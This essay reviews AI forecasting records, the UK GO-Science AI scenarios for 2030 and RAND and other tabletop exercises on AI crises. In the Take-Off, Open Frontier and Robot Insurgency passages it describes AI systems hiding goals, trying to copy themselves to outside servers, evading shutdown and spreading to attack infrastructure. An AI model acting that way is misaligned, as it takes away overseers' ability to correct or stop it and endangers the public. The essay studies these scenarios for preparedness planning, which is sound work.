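AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. A forecast of 2.3 per cent is not necessarily mistaken when the event happens, because about one in 43 such events should happen. But all four of these events happened. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500. They were not independent, since the same advances in language models helped with all four, so the results were closer to one large surprise for these forecasters than to four separate ones.

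The forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The forecasters seem to have found it hard to tell in advance which technology was about to take off. General pessimism about technology cannot explain this pattern of errors, and neither can exponential growth bias, which would have made people expect too little carbon capture.

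The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on all these questions, so their errors were smaller on AI but larger on hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This result gives only limited support for extrapolating AI trends. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that moved slowly. A no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, and a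 planner using a trend rule still has to choose which period of past data to extrapolate.

The tournament also aimed to find out whether short-run accuracy could show whose views about distant catastrophes to trust. So far it can't, because the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. A government that hired only the most accurate forecasters would still have to choose between very different opinions about the extreme cases.

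### Forecasts one year ahead

Most of the 421 participants in the AI Digest survey for 2025 came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

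| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
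| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench, but the combined figure for FrontierMath makes the forecasters look a little more accurate than they were. OpenAI released its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2 to about 24 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent too low before the release and about 10 per cent too high afterwards. Forecasters overreacted to a single new model, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

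Participants who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, so belief in a fast timetable does not explain the success. But both groups had a much easier task than the tournament's participants, who had to forecast almost three years ahead.

Most of these questions also could not reveal exponential growth bias. A test score cannot keep doubling because it stops at 100 per cent, and a sensible guess between today's score and the maximum will never miss by a factor of ten. Revenue has no such ceiling, and it was the only quantity in the survey that was growing exponentially. Some of the most bullish people in the field made revenue forecasts that were too low by a factor of 1.9.

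About half of that error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey listed the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have produced about $22 billion. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold over the next year. When a quantity grows that quickly, using data a few months old can cause as large an error as misjudging the growth rate.

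Forecasters were also too confident about revenue. Roughly a third of those who answered each question added a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 per cent of the ranges contained the outcome, but on revenue only 58 per cent did. This is weak evidence about calibration, because each question has only one outcome and a single surprise can make everyone wrong at once. Still, it suggests that even people who allow for uncertainty may allow too little when growth compounds.

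Their forecasts of AI's other effects were mixed. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. They expected about three times as much public concern about technology as polls measured. Epoch AI suggests that people predict benchmark scores better than effects partly because they have more good data on scores to extrapolate from.

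### Disagreement over what capable AI would do

A forecast of AI's economic effects combines a guess about how capable AI will become and a guess about what capable AI will do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a survey about the United States of economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents gave an overall forecast, then a forecast for each of three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and the probability of each scenario.

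In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does years of research in months or days. All three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, and participants had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it.

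If a forecaster's answers are consistent, the overall growth forecast G is the average of the three conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities:

G = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and each g is the growth expected in that scenario. Two people can disagree about G because they disagree about the p's or about the g's. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and both expect growth of 2 per cent otherwise. If one expects 3 per cent growth under rapid progress and the other 10 per cent, their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 3.6 per cent, even though they agree on how likely rapid AI progress is.

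Karger and colleagues found that differing beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI explained more of the variation in experts' long-run forecasts than differing beliefs about the pace of AI progress. The average economist gave a 61.4 per cent probability to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Yet every group's median overall forecast was for annual economic growth of 2.5 per cent, not much above the 2 per cent that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run.

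Even when they assumed rapid progress, experts forecast growth of only around 4 per cent a year by 2050, and economists forecast 3.5 per cent. At 4 per cent the economy doubles in 18 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 per cent. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and AI to cause about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. These would be large changes, but the United States has seen growth and participation at such levels before. Some theorists expect much faster growth. In one economic model that Karger and colleagues cite, productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year once AI can do most people's work, and so doubles in little more than four years.

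The economists had reasons for forecasting 4 per cent, including slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the decades that earlier technologies took to spread, so the figure is not necessarily a result of exponential growth bias. The hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts show that such delays are real. The revenue forecasts give more reason to expect fast growth, but $30 billion was only about a thousandth of American output, so AI companies' sales can grow fast for years while the national growth rate stays ordinary. Neither record settles the matter, and nobody can score a forecast that assumes rapid progress unless rapid progress happens.

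The finding means that better measurements of AI would leave much of the disagreement among planners unresolved. Two ministries could agree that the rapid scenario had arrived and still disagree about whether to expect mass unemployment. To settle that, they would need separate evidence about jobs, prices and adoption.

### Forecasts as material for scenarios and triggers

Long-range forecasts are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review, note that between two surveys a year apart, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, and their date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. The field has few forecasts old enough to check, and leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years because models approach the top score. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to use forecasts to construct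 scenarios rather than treat them as estimates to optimise around. Planners should also agree on observations that would make them revise their assumptions. Such an observation would trigger a reassessment rather than an automatic response.

The record fairly strongly supports the advice against relying on central forecasts. A ministry that had planned around the superforecasters' central expectations in 2022 would have been unprepared for the AI of 2025, and one that had relied on the experts' expectations for carbon capture would have counted on tonnes that were never captured. Neither the tournament nor the survey tested whether scenarios lead to better decisions, because neither compared planners who used scenarios with planners who did not.

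The general case for triggers is stronger than the case for some of the review's examples. Forecasters did reasonably well on benchmarks a year ahead and poorly over nearly three years, which favours plans that people revise often. The old revenue figure in the AI Digest survey also supports the review's recommendation that governments track indicators continuously, because annual assessments will be too slow. But a trigger works only if someone can tell when it has happened. One of the review's examples is AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, five times the length at which METR's measurements become unreliable. The other example is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Whether that had happened would depend heavily on what counts as automation, as Google DeepMind's mix of AI-written code and human steering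 shows.

Sarma and colleagues also want triggers to match the decision. Evidence about capabilities should trigger safety measures, and observed changes in the labour market should trigger help for workers. This fits the results of Karger and colleagues, since evidence about capabilities leaves so much uncertainty about economic effects. However, help that waits for visible job losses will arrive late if the losses come quickly, and only a forecast could have justified starting earlier.

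Choosing which scenarios to plan for also requires forecasts of how plausible each one is. In 2022, a planner who left out everything with a probability below 5 per cent would have excluded an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 using the superforecasters' estimate of 2.3 per cent, but included it using the experts' estimate of 8.6 per cent. The review suggests considering how serious a future would be and how unprepared the government is for it, as well as how plausible it is. This makes the choice less sensitive to a difference of a few percentage points, though it is still open to the objection that such reasoning can justify preparing for anything.

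## The UK government's five AI scenarios for 2030

Scenario planners write several contrasting accounts of the future and check how a policy would fare in each, so they do not first have to agree on which is most likely. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote five AI scenarios for 2030. It replaced them in June 2026 with a new set for the same year, and comparing the two sets shows how quickly such scenarios go out of date.

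Scenario planning began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote out ways in which a nuclear war might start and unfold, a subject he thought planners avoided. Government agencies in the United States and France adopted scenarios in the same decade, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) recount in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. The oil company Shell followed in the late 1960s, and its response to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973 made the method famous. By 1981, 38 per cent of the companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American firms, reported using it. Shell's success is weak evidence for the method, however, because one company's experience of one crisis can't show that the scenarios caused the success.

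### From 32 combinations to five

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method behind the first set of scenarios. With help from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 factors that were important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how much countries would cooperate.

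The team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each uncertainty in 2030. On ownership, for example, either a few large technology companies would control access or start-ups and open-source developers would have strong systems of their own. The five uncertainties together gave 32 possible combinations.

To shorten the list, GO-Science used morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many variables that nobody can quantify. Analysts compare each outcome on one axis with each outcome on the others and rule out implausible pairs. Five axes with two outcomes each produce 32 combinations and 40 such pairs, and each pair appears in eight combinations. Ruling out very weak AI in very heavy use, for instance, would eliminate eight combinations. This analysis left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote these up as narratives,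 restoring the intermediate outcomes it had left out for simplicity.

The procedure is good at removing contradictions, but it relies on the experts' judgment of what is plausible, so it also removes any future they all find absurd. This is a weakness because planners use scenarios partly to guard against assumptions that all the experts share. In 2022, superforecasters gave low odds to an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics, which is some reason to worry about this.

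### The five futures of the 2026 set

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) kept the original uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, labour displacement. Labour displacement had been part of the uncertainty about AI use, but firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
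|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high distribution score means that many companies compete and the best systems are affordable, and a high security score means that AI acts as intended and misuse is limited. The scores are relative to the range that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

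In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems hold back adoption, and the economy barely benefits. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply, but criminals and hostile states use AI to run cyberattacks that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. A ministry that assumed slow progress was safe would be unprepared for these attacks and losses of control.

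In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Under Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and the economy booms while unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly all of the market, firms replace their staff, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Productivity rises sharply, but British growth falls because people without work spend less and much of the profit goes abroad.

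Because these two scenarios share a capability score, a department can examine what else might differ between them. This design is sensible because the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed widely about the effects of highly capable AI.

### Take-Off

Take-Off is the only scenario with an intelligence explosion. From 2029, its best AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They do decades of science in years, although some bottlenecks remain, such as clinical trials for new drugs.

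The American government and the country's leading AI companies have formed a partnership that controls the most advanced systems. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months after the American government, and the public several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. Each side fears that the other could use even a small lead to disable its defences through cyberattacks, so both adopt AI quickly and give safety a low priority.

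During training, the leading system acquires and hides goals that its developers did not intend or notice, including resisting human control. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but incidents look isolated, fixes appear to work, and nobody can follow its internal reasoning well enough to check for hidden goals. The arms race makes it easy to dismiss concerns, and by 2030 the system controls critical infrastructure. Officials and managers still sign off major decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand.

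Economic growth reaches post-war boom levels while unemployment rises above recession levels. This can happen because investment and spending by wealthy owners replace much of the demand that used to come from workers. GO-Science says that by 2040 the AI could take extreme measures to keep or extend its power, in the worst case threatening human existence.

The warning signs in Take-Off are weak and have innocent explanations, so a government that waited for a clear incident would probably act too late. British officials would also have little chance to examine the best systems early. The scenario begins two and a half years after the publication date, and some measures a government might want would take longer than that to put in place.

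Take-Off combines the fastest progress with the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so if a policy fails in it, officials can't easily tell whether speed or misaligned AI caused the failure. The 2023 set had two scenarios with the highest capability score, one rated 1 for safety and the other 4. GO-Science merged them because they overlapped, which removed the case where progress is very fast but safety measures mostly work. A department could reconstruct that case from Annex A, which describes the three levels of capability separately.

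### How the first set aged

The lowest AI capability level in the 2026 scenarios resembles the highest in the 2023 scenarios in at least one respect, which is that the AI can handle long tasks. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, one of the 2023 scenarios, a company claims by 2030 to have built an AI with human-level general ability. One of its remarkable features is that it can work on the same task for several days or weeks. Annex A of the 2026 revision describes AI that has progressed slowly but can still complete programming and similar tasks that would take an experienced person days. However, the system imagined in 2023 could also do almost any task without specific training and might have been able to improve itself.

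The old pessimistic scenario, AI Disappoints, went out of date more completely. In it, systems still struggle with multi-step reasoning in 2030 and usually need close supervision. It included a financial bust in 2025 as AI companies failed to deliver, but capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The first set of scenarios also placed the breakthrough to highly autonomous AI agents in the late 2020s, but by 2026 GO-Science was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks as already existing.

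Some of the old material held up well. One suggested turning point for 2025 was that authoritarian states would begin to market capable, competitively priced AI worldwide. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent.

Annex C lists changes to individual scenarios, a few of which fix mistakes in the original reasoning. The adoption score in the scenario of mass job losses rose from 3 to 5, because AI can't displace workers on that scale unless most firms use it. The safety score in the most extreme scenario fell from 4 to 1 to fit its theme of lost control. The pessimistic scenario's adoption score fell from 2 to 1, even though AI is widely used in the new version. A 1 now means the lowest level still plausible by 2030, so scores from the two editions are not directly comparable.

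GO-Science gives no expiry date for either set of scenarios. It published the first set, dated January 2024, in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later. The team rewrote every narrative and all of the supporting evidence but kept the uncertainties almost unchanged. This suggests that the framework can last for years, while the narratives need replacing every year or two. A 15-month delay before publication therefore takes up much of the time in which the narratives are useful.

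The revision may also already underestimate the pace of progress. It cites a rise in METR's time horizon from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling time of about three months, but its evidence annex still gives seven. In the trajectory labelled a continuation of current trends, by 2030 AI can do tasks that take a person a month or longer. A month of full-time work is less than four doublings from 12 hours, so METR's measure would reach it in 2028 at a seven-month doubling time and in 2027 at a four-month one. The comparison is rough because GO-Science has in mind reliable work of many kinds, and METR's measure is narrower. Still, officials who treat the middle scenarios as "business as usual" may be planning for AI progress to slow down.

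### Backcasting, stress tests and shocks

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards from 2030 to today, listing what would have to happen at each stage. They separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence. If they wanted the international safety standards of Augmented Growth, for example, they would find that countries first need a way to check one another's compliance, a problem that remains unsolved even in that scenario.

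A policy stress test checks how an existing proposal would fare in each of the five scenarios. Suppose a ministry plans to retrain junior accountants as data analysts. In Slow Burn, the plan reaches the right people, because accountancy is among the hardest-hit sectors and the most junior staff lose their jobs. But few new kinds of job appear, and workers who change career often have to accept much lower pay. In Open Frontier, layoffs are larger, so more people need retraining, but data analysis is also exposed to AI. In Augmented Growth, the plan could succeed if it taught people to direct teams of AI agents. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, it fails because AI can also do data analysis, and most of the remaining openings involve manual skill or human contact. Falling income tax receipts would also make the plan harder to fund in these two scenarios. The ministry might therefore offer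 courses in several kinds of work, including care and skilled trades, and decide in advance when to move money between them.

Officials can also add a shock to a scenario. GO-Science suggests looking at policies that may fail, trends that may stop and unexpected events. In one of its examples, governments and companies agree on safety checks, but the checks do not work because nobody can test a very general AI in every possible application.

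In the worked example, the Department of Health and Social Care treated high AI capability as given, because its strategic question was how the health and care system would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI. It then restated four of the other uncertainties in its own terms. For instance, access became whether the system had the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and cooperation became whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it.

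The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended each further into the future. It compared their effects on patients, staff, the health system, the care system and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the results were credible. Analysts coded the interviews by theme and used them to refine the scenarios.

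By treating high capability as given, the department could concentrate on choices it could influence. But it also dropped the two scenarios in which a health service could suffer by relying too much on AI. If the department trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans, it would be short of staff in Slow Burn, where the public resists the use of AI in healthcare. With Open Frontier, it could have tested how hospitals would cope with frequent cyberattacks using cheap, widely available models. An action that works in the three remaining scenarios is robust only if capability turns out to be high. In its account of the exercise, GO-Science names no policy that the department changed as a result, so the exercise is better evidence that officials can adapt the scenarios than that doing so improves decisions.

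### No probabilities and no British policy

GO-Science declines to estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that under deep uncertainty even the range of outcomes is unknown, so calculating probabilities will not resolve the uncertainty. Assigning probabilities is also difficult because the five scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent.

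Users still have to decide how much money and attention each future deserves, and if they aren't given probabilities, they will rely on their own unstated ones. The health department in effect gave the low-capability futures no weight. A reasonable compromise would be to give rough probability ranges for the three levels of capability, which are mutually exclusive at any given date, but not for the full scenarios. Karger and colleagues did something similar in their survey, which showed that forecasters can answer such questions but did not show that their answers are right. Even wide ranges would let a department check whether a precaution passes the break-even test described earlier.

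Both sets also leave out any new policy by the British government. If a scenario already contained a new AI law, officials could not use it to see what the law would change. In the first set, GO-Science acknowledged that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. It left out largely favourable futures because most of its experts thought good outcomes would need intervention. The revision added Augmented Growth for balance.

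Augmented Growth fits the rule poorly. It includes safety standards established by allies including the Five Eyes countries, of which Britain is one, and public services transformed by AI. Neither seems possible without decisions by the UK government. Officials who use the scenario as a neutral background may count the benefits of policies that nobody has yet adopted.

A more practical objection is that the scenarios describe worlds but not what a government must be able to do in them. A department reading Take-Off learns that a deceptive AI may control critical systems, but not whether it needs engineers who can run those systems by hand or a legal power to disconnect the AI. GO-Science kept the set broad so that every department could use it, and it expects each to work out the consequences for its own field. This approach is defensible, but it leaves the hardest part to departments with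 less expertise in AI, and deriving response capabilities from scenarios is a separate discipline. The set also has no list of indicators, so officials have to work out for themselves what to measure to tell which future is approaching.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, came closer to drawing conclusions with its own five scenarios, published in July 2025. They range from a new AI winter, in which progress and investment collapse, to an intelligence explosion. According to CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, it chose them to be varied and thought-provoking as well as plausible. Its staff wrote them with structured feedback from an independent expert group and informal advice from other scenario projects.

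CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* finds rapid transformation across its scenarios, whatever level of capability they assume, and argues that rules which take years to put in place will come too late. That may well be right, but agreement between scenarios from one team is not independent evidence, because the same assumptions can shape all of them. In GO-Science's Slow Burn, AI brings little economic change by 2030, so slow rule-making would do less harm. Using scenario sets from two organisations is an easy way to find such differences. GO-Science wants to give the whole government a shared baseline, and a second set would also reduce the risk that every department shares the same blind spots.

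### Whether scenarios change officials' judgement

Planners have used scenarios for about seventy years, but researchers have seldom tested them in experiments. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) count 23 ways of creating scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. They attribute the lack of experiments partly to a belief that laboratories are too simple to reproduce the setting of real strategic decisions.

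Laboratory results on scenario planning are mostly encouraging. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) report that the method reduced framing bias among 252 graduate management students. This bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented another way, for example as a loss instead of a gain. The method also improved the students' decisions more than traditional planning tools did. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business strategy game were better at abandoning an approach that had stopped working if they had analysed several scenarios, though the effect depended on their earlier performance. Findings on overconfidence conflict. After using scenarios, business students in a 1993 experiment gave wider ranges for their forecasts, whereas psychology students in a 1996 experiment became more confident.

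Phadnis and colleagues tested practitioners in day-long workshops at three American transport organisations, where officials and company managers judged real investments over a 30-year horizon. At a port, participants assessed 15 investments before the workshop, again after studying one scenario, and once more after hearing the results from all of them. By the end, 69 per cent of the judgements had changed, but average confidence had barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale up to 1. That is disappointing if the aim of using scenarios is to cure overconfidence.

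Studying a single scenario tended to make participants more favourable to investments that were useful in it. When they changed their minds about such an investment, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all changed judgements. This result is partly circular, because the participants' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. Participants who had been completely certain beforehand changed only about 37 per cent of their judgements, roughly half the overall rate. If the same holds for AI, officials with the firmest views will learn the least from a single scenario, and the others may give too much weight to the one they study.

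People favoured flexibility more after seeing several scenarios. In a study by Phadnis and colleagues, 27 experts at a federal transport agency chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, with options ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent after the experts saw the scenarios. Monitoring and adapting requires this shift, but the study had no control group, so a day of discussion with other experts might have produced some of it without any scenarios. The study also did not measure how long the new preferences lasted.

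## RAND's crisis exercises on advanced AI

RAND puts a group of people into a fictional crisis and asks what they would advise the American president to do. It does this to find missing powers and plans, which scenarios alone rarely reveal. The exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at every intellectual task, and the less capable systems that may come before it. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios when RAND published its first results in October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

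### How a "Day After" exercise works

Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security crises. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent their post in the game but need not imitate any real office-holder. They do not prepare beforehand, and the session takes two hours.

RAND writes the scenario in advance and divides it into two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis that has just begun. The players ask questions, work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss options from their fictional staffs and agree on advice if they can. In the second turn, the crisis develops further, usually for the worse. The players repeat these steps, then review their earlier advice. Some groups also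 discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

The crisis is set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like today's. This keeps the game simple, but if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow 8- to 23-fold over that period. Players therefore use today's defences against a future attacker.

Notetakers record which questions the players' advice depended on, which response capabilities (things a government can do in a crisis) they wanted, and which plans they wished someone had written. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from all sessions of a scenario. The notes also cover needs that players only implied, so some of the published findings are the analysts' inferences.

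### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials had a session to themselves. Findings from only one or two sessions may therefore come mostly from analysts, while those from all four also draw on a group of experienced officials.

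In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the government learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate.

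The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so players in every session suggested that the government invest in faster attribution of AI-enabled attacks.

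The players also looked for no-regret actions, which help in nearly every case considered and backfire in none. They proposed protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating data centres fits that definition poorly because, although it may make sense whoever the attacker is, it cuts off everyone who relies on them. The players also did not know how much social and economic damage their emergency measures would do.

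All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but all doubted that the government could do so on a wide scale. They therefore wanted to know whether the government could switch off only the riskiest machines. They had no detailed list of vulnerable infrastructure, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Companies own the machines, many of which come from abroad, and officials would depend on network owners to find out what the AI was doing. Players were unsure what arrangement would let the government order a shutdown and have companies carry it out. Some suggested building shutdown switches into the machines, which raised concerns about civil rights and whether a switch would still work in a compromised system.

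Communication was another weak point. Every group favored international cooperation against a rogue AI, including with China, and players suggested setting up a back channel before any crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications everyone planned to use. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

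In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they did not know what would work. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far, and that backup systems and a detailed plan would have to be in place beforehand.

### Viral Uplift and the European exercises

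RAND published the results of a larger series in April 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus created with AI, causing a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

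The players' advice again depended on a few disputed judgements. They disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also debated when to escalate against an adversary and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, followed by monitoring the spread of biological weapons and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence.

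In Robot Insurgency, better evidence about the attacker could have ended the main argument, but evidence alone would not settle how much research a country should give up for safety, because that is partly a dispute about values. Early warning is a sensible first choice because a government needs to detect a new disease quickly whichever side is right, and whether or not AI helped cause it.

RAND's European branch ran the same kind of exercise with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the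 model's developer. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

### The Canadian workshop and the case for prevention

A Canadian exercise led to quite different advice. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people from the security services, AI research and industry took part, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. They considered five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI has stalled, and in another, advanced and mostly controllable AI has made society more fragile. The other three involve superintelligence,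 meaning AI far more capable than people. In one of these, rival powers each control a superintelligence, in another, a single actor controls the only one, and in the last, nobody can control it.

The Canadian report mainly emphasizes international cooperation to prevent the worst cases. It recommends that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the global risk tolerable. Smith and colleagues doubt that the American government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because AGI's effects are so uncertain. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want to prepare for them.

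The formats explain part of the difference. Players with two hours to respond to an incident that has just killed 26 people have little time to discuss a treaty, which is easier to consider in a discussion about 2030. Canada also has little direct control over the leading AI companies, so agreements with other countries matter more to it. The Canadian report is weaker evidence of what officials think because it combines the discussion with background literature and does not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

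The main disagreement is whether a government could still do anything useful after losing control of an AI system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack. RAND's players similarly doubted that any response would work against agents that had already spread worldwide. The Canadians are right to stress prevention for that extreme case. Response plans are most useful in less extreme cases, where acting a few days sooner could determine whether the government regains control.

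Detailed plans for such cases are still at an early stage. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), advises governments to help protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and developers to build in security from the start. The White House's AI Action Plan tasked the National Institute of Standards and Technology with adding AI to existing incident response frameworks. In May 2026, the institute's presentation *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still "sketching the problem space".

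### Whether the scenario dictates the lesson

Exercises are good at exposing gaps that someone can check afterwards. If a player wants to shut down a fleet of delivery robots and nobody in the room can name a law that allows it, a government lawyer can find out whether one exists. A player who asks what happens if the telephones stop working can reveal that a plan depends on them. Exercises also reveal disagreements, such as the one over civilians destroying machines, that officials would otherwise discover during the emergency.

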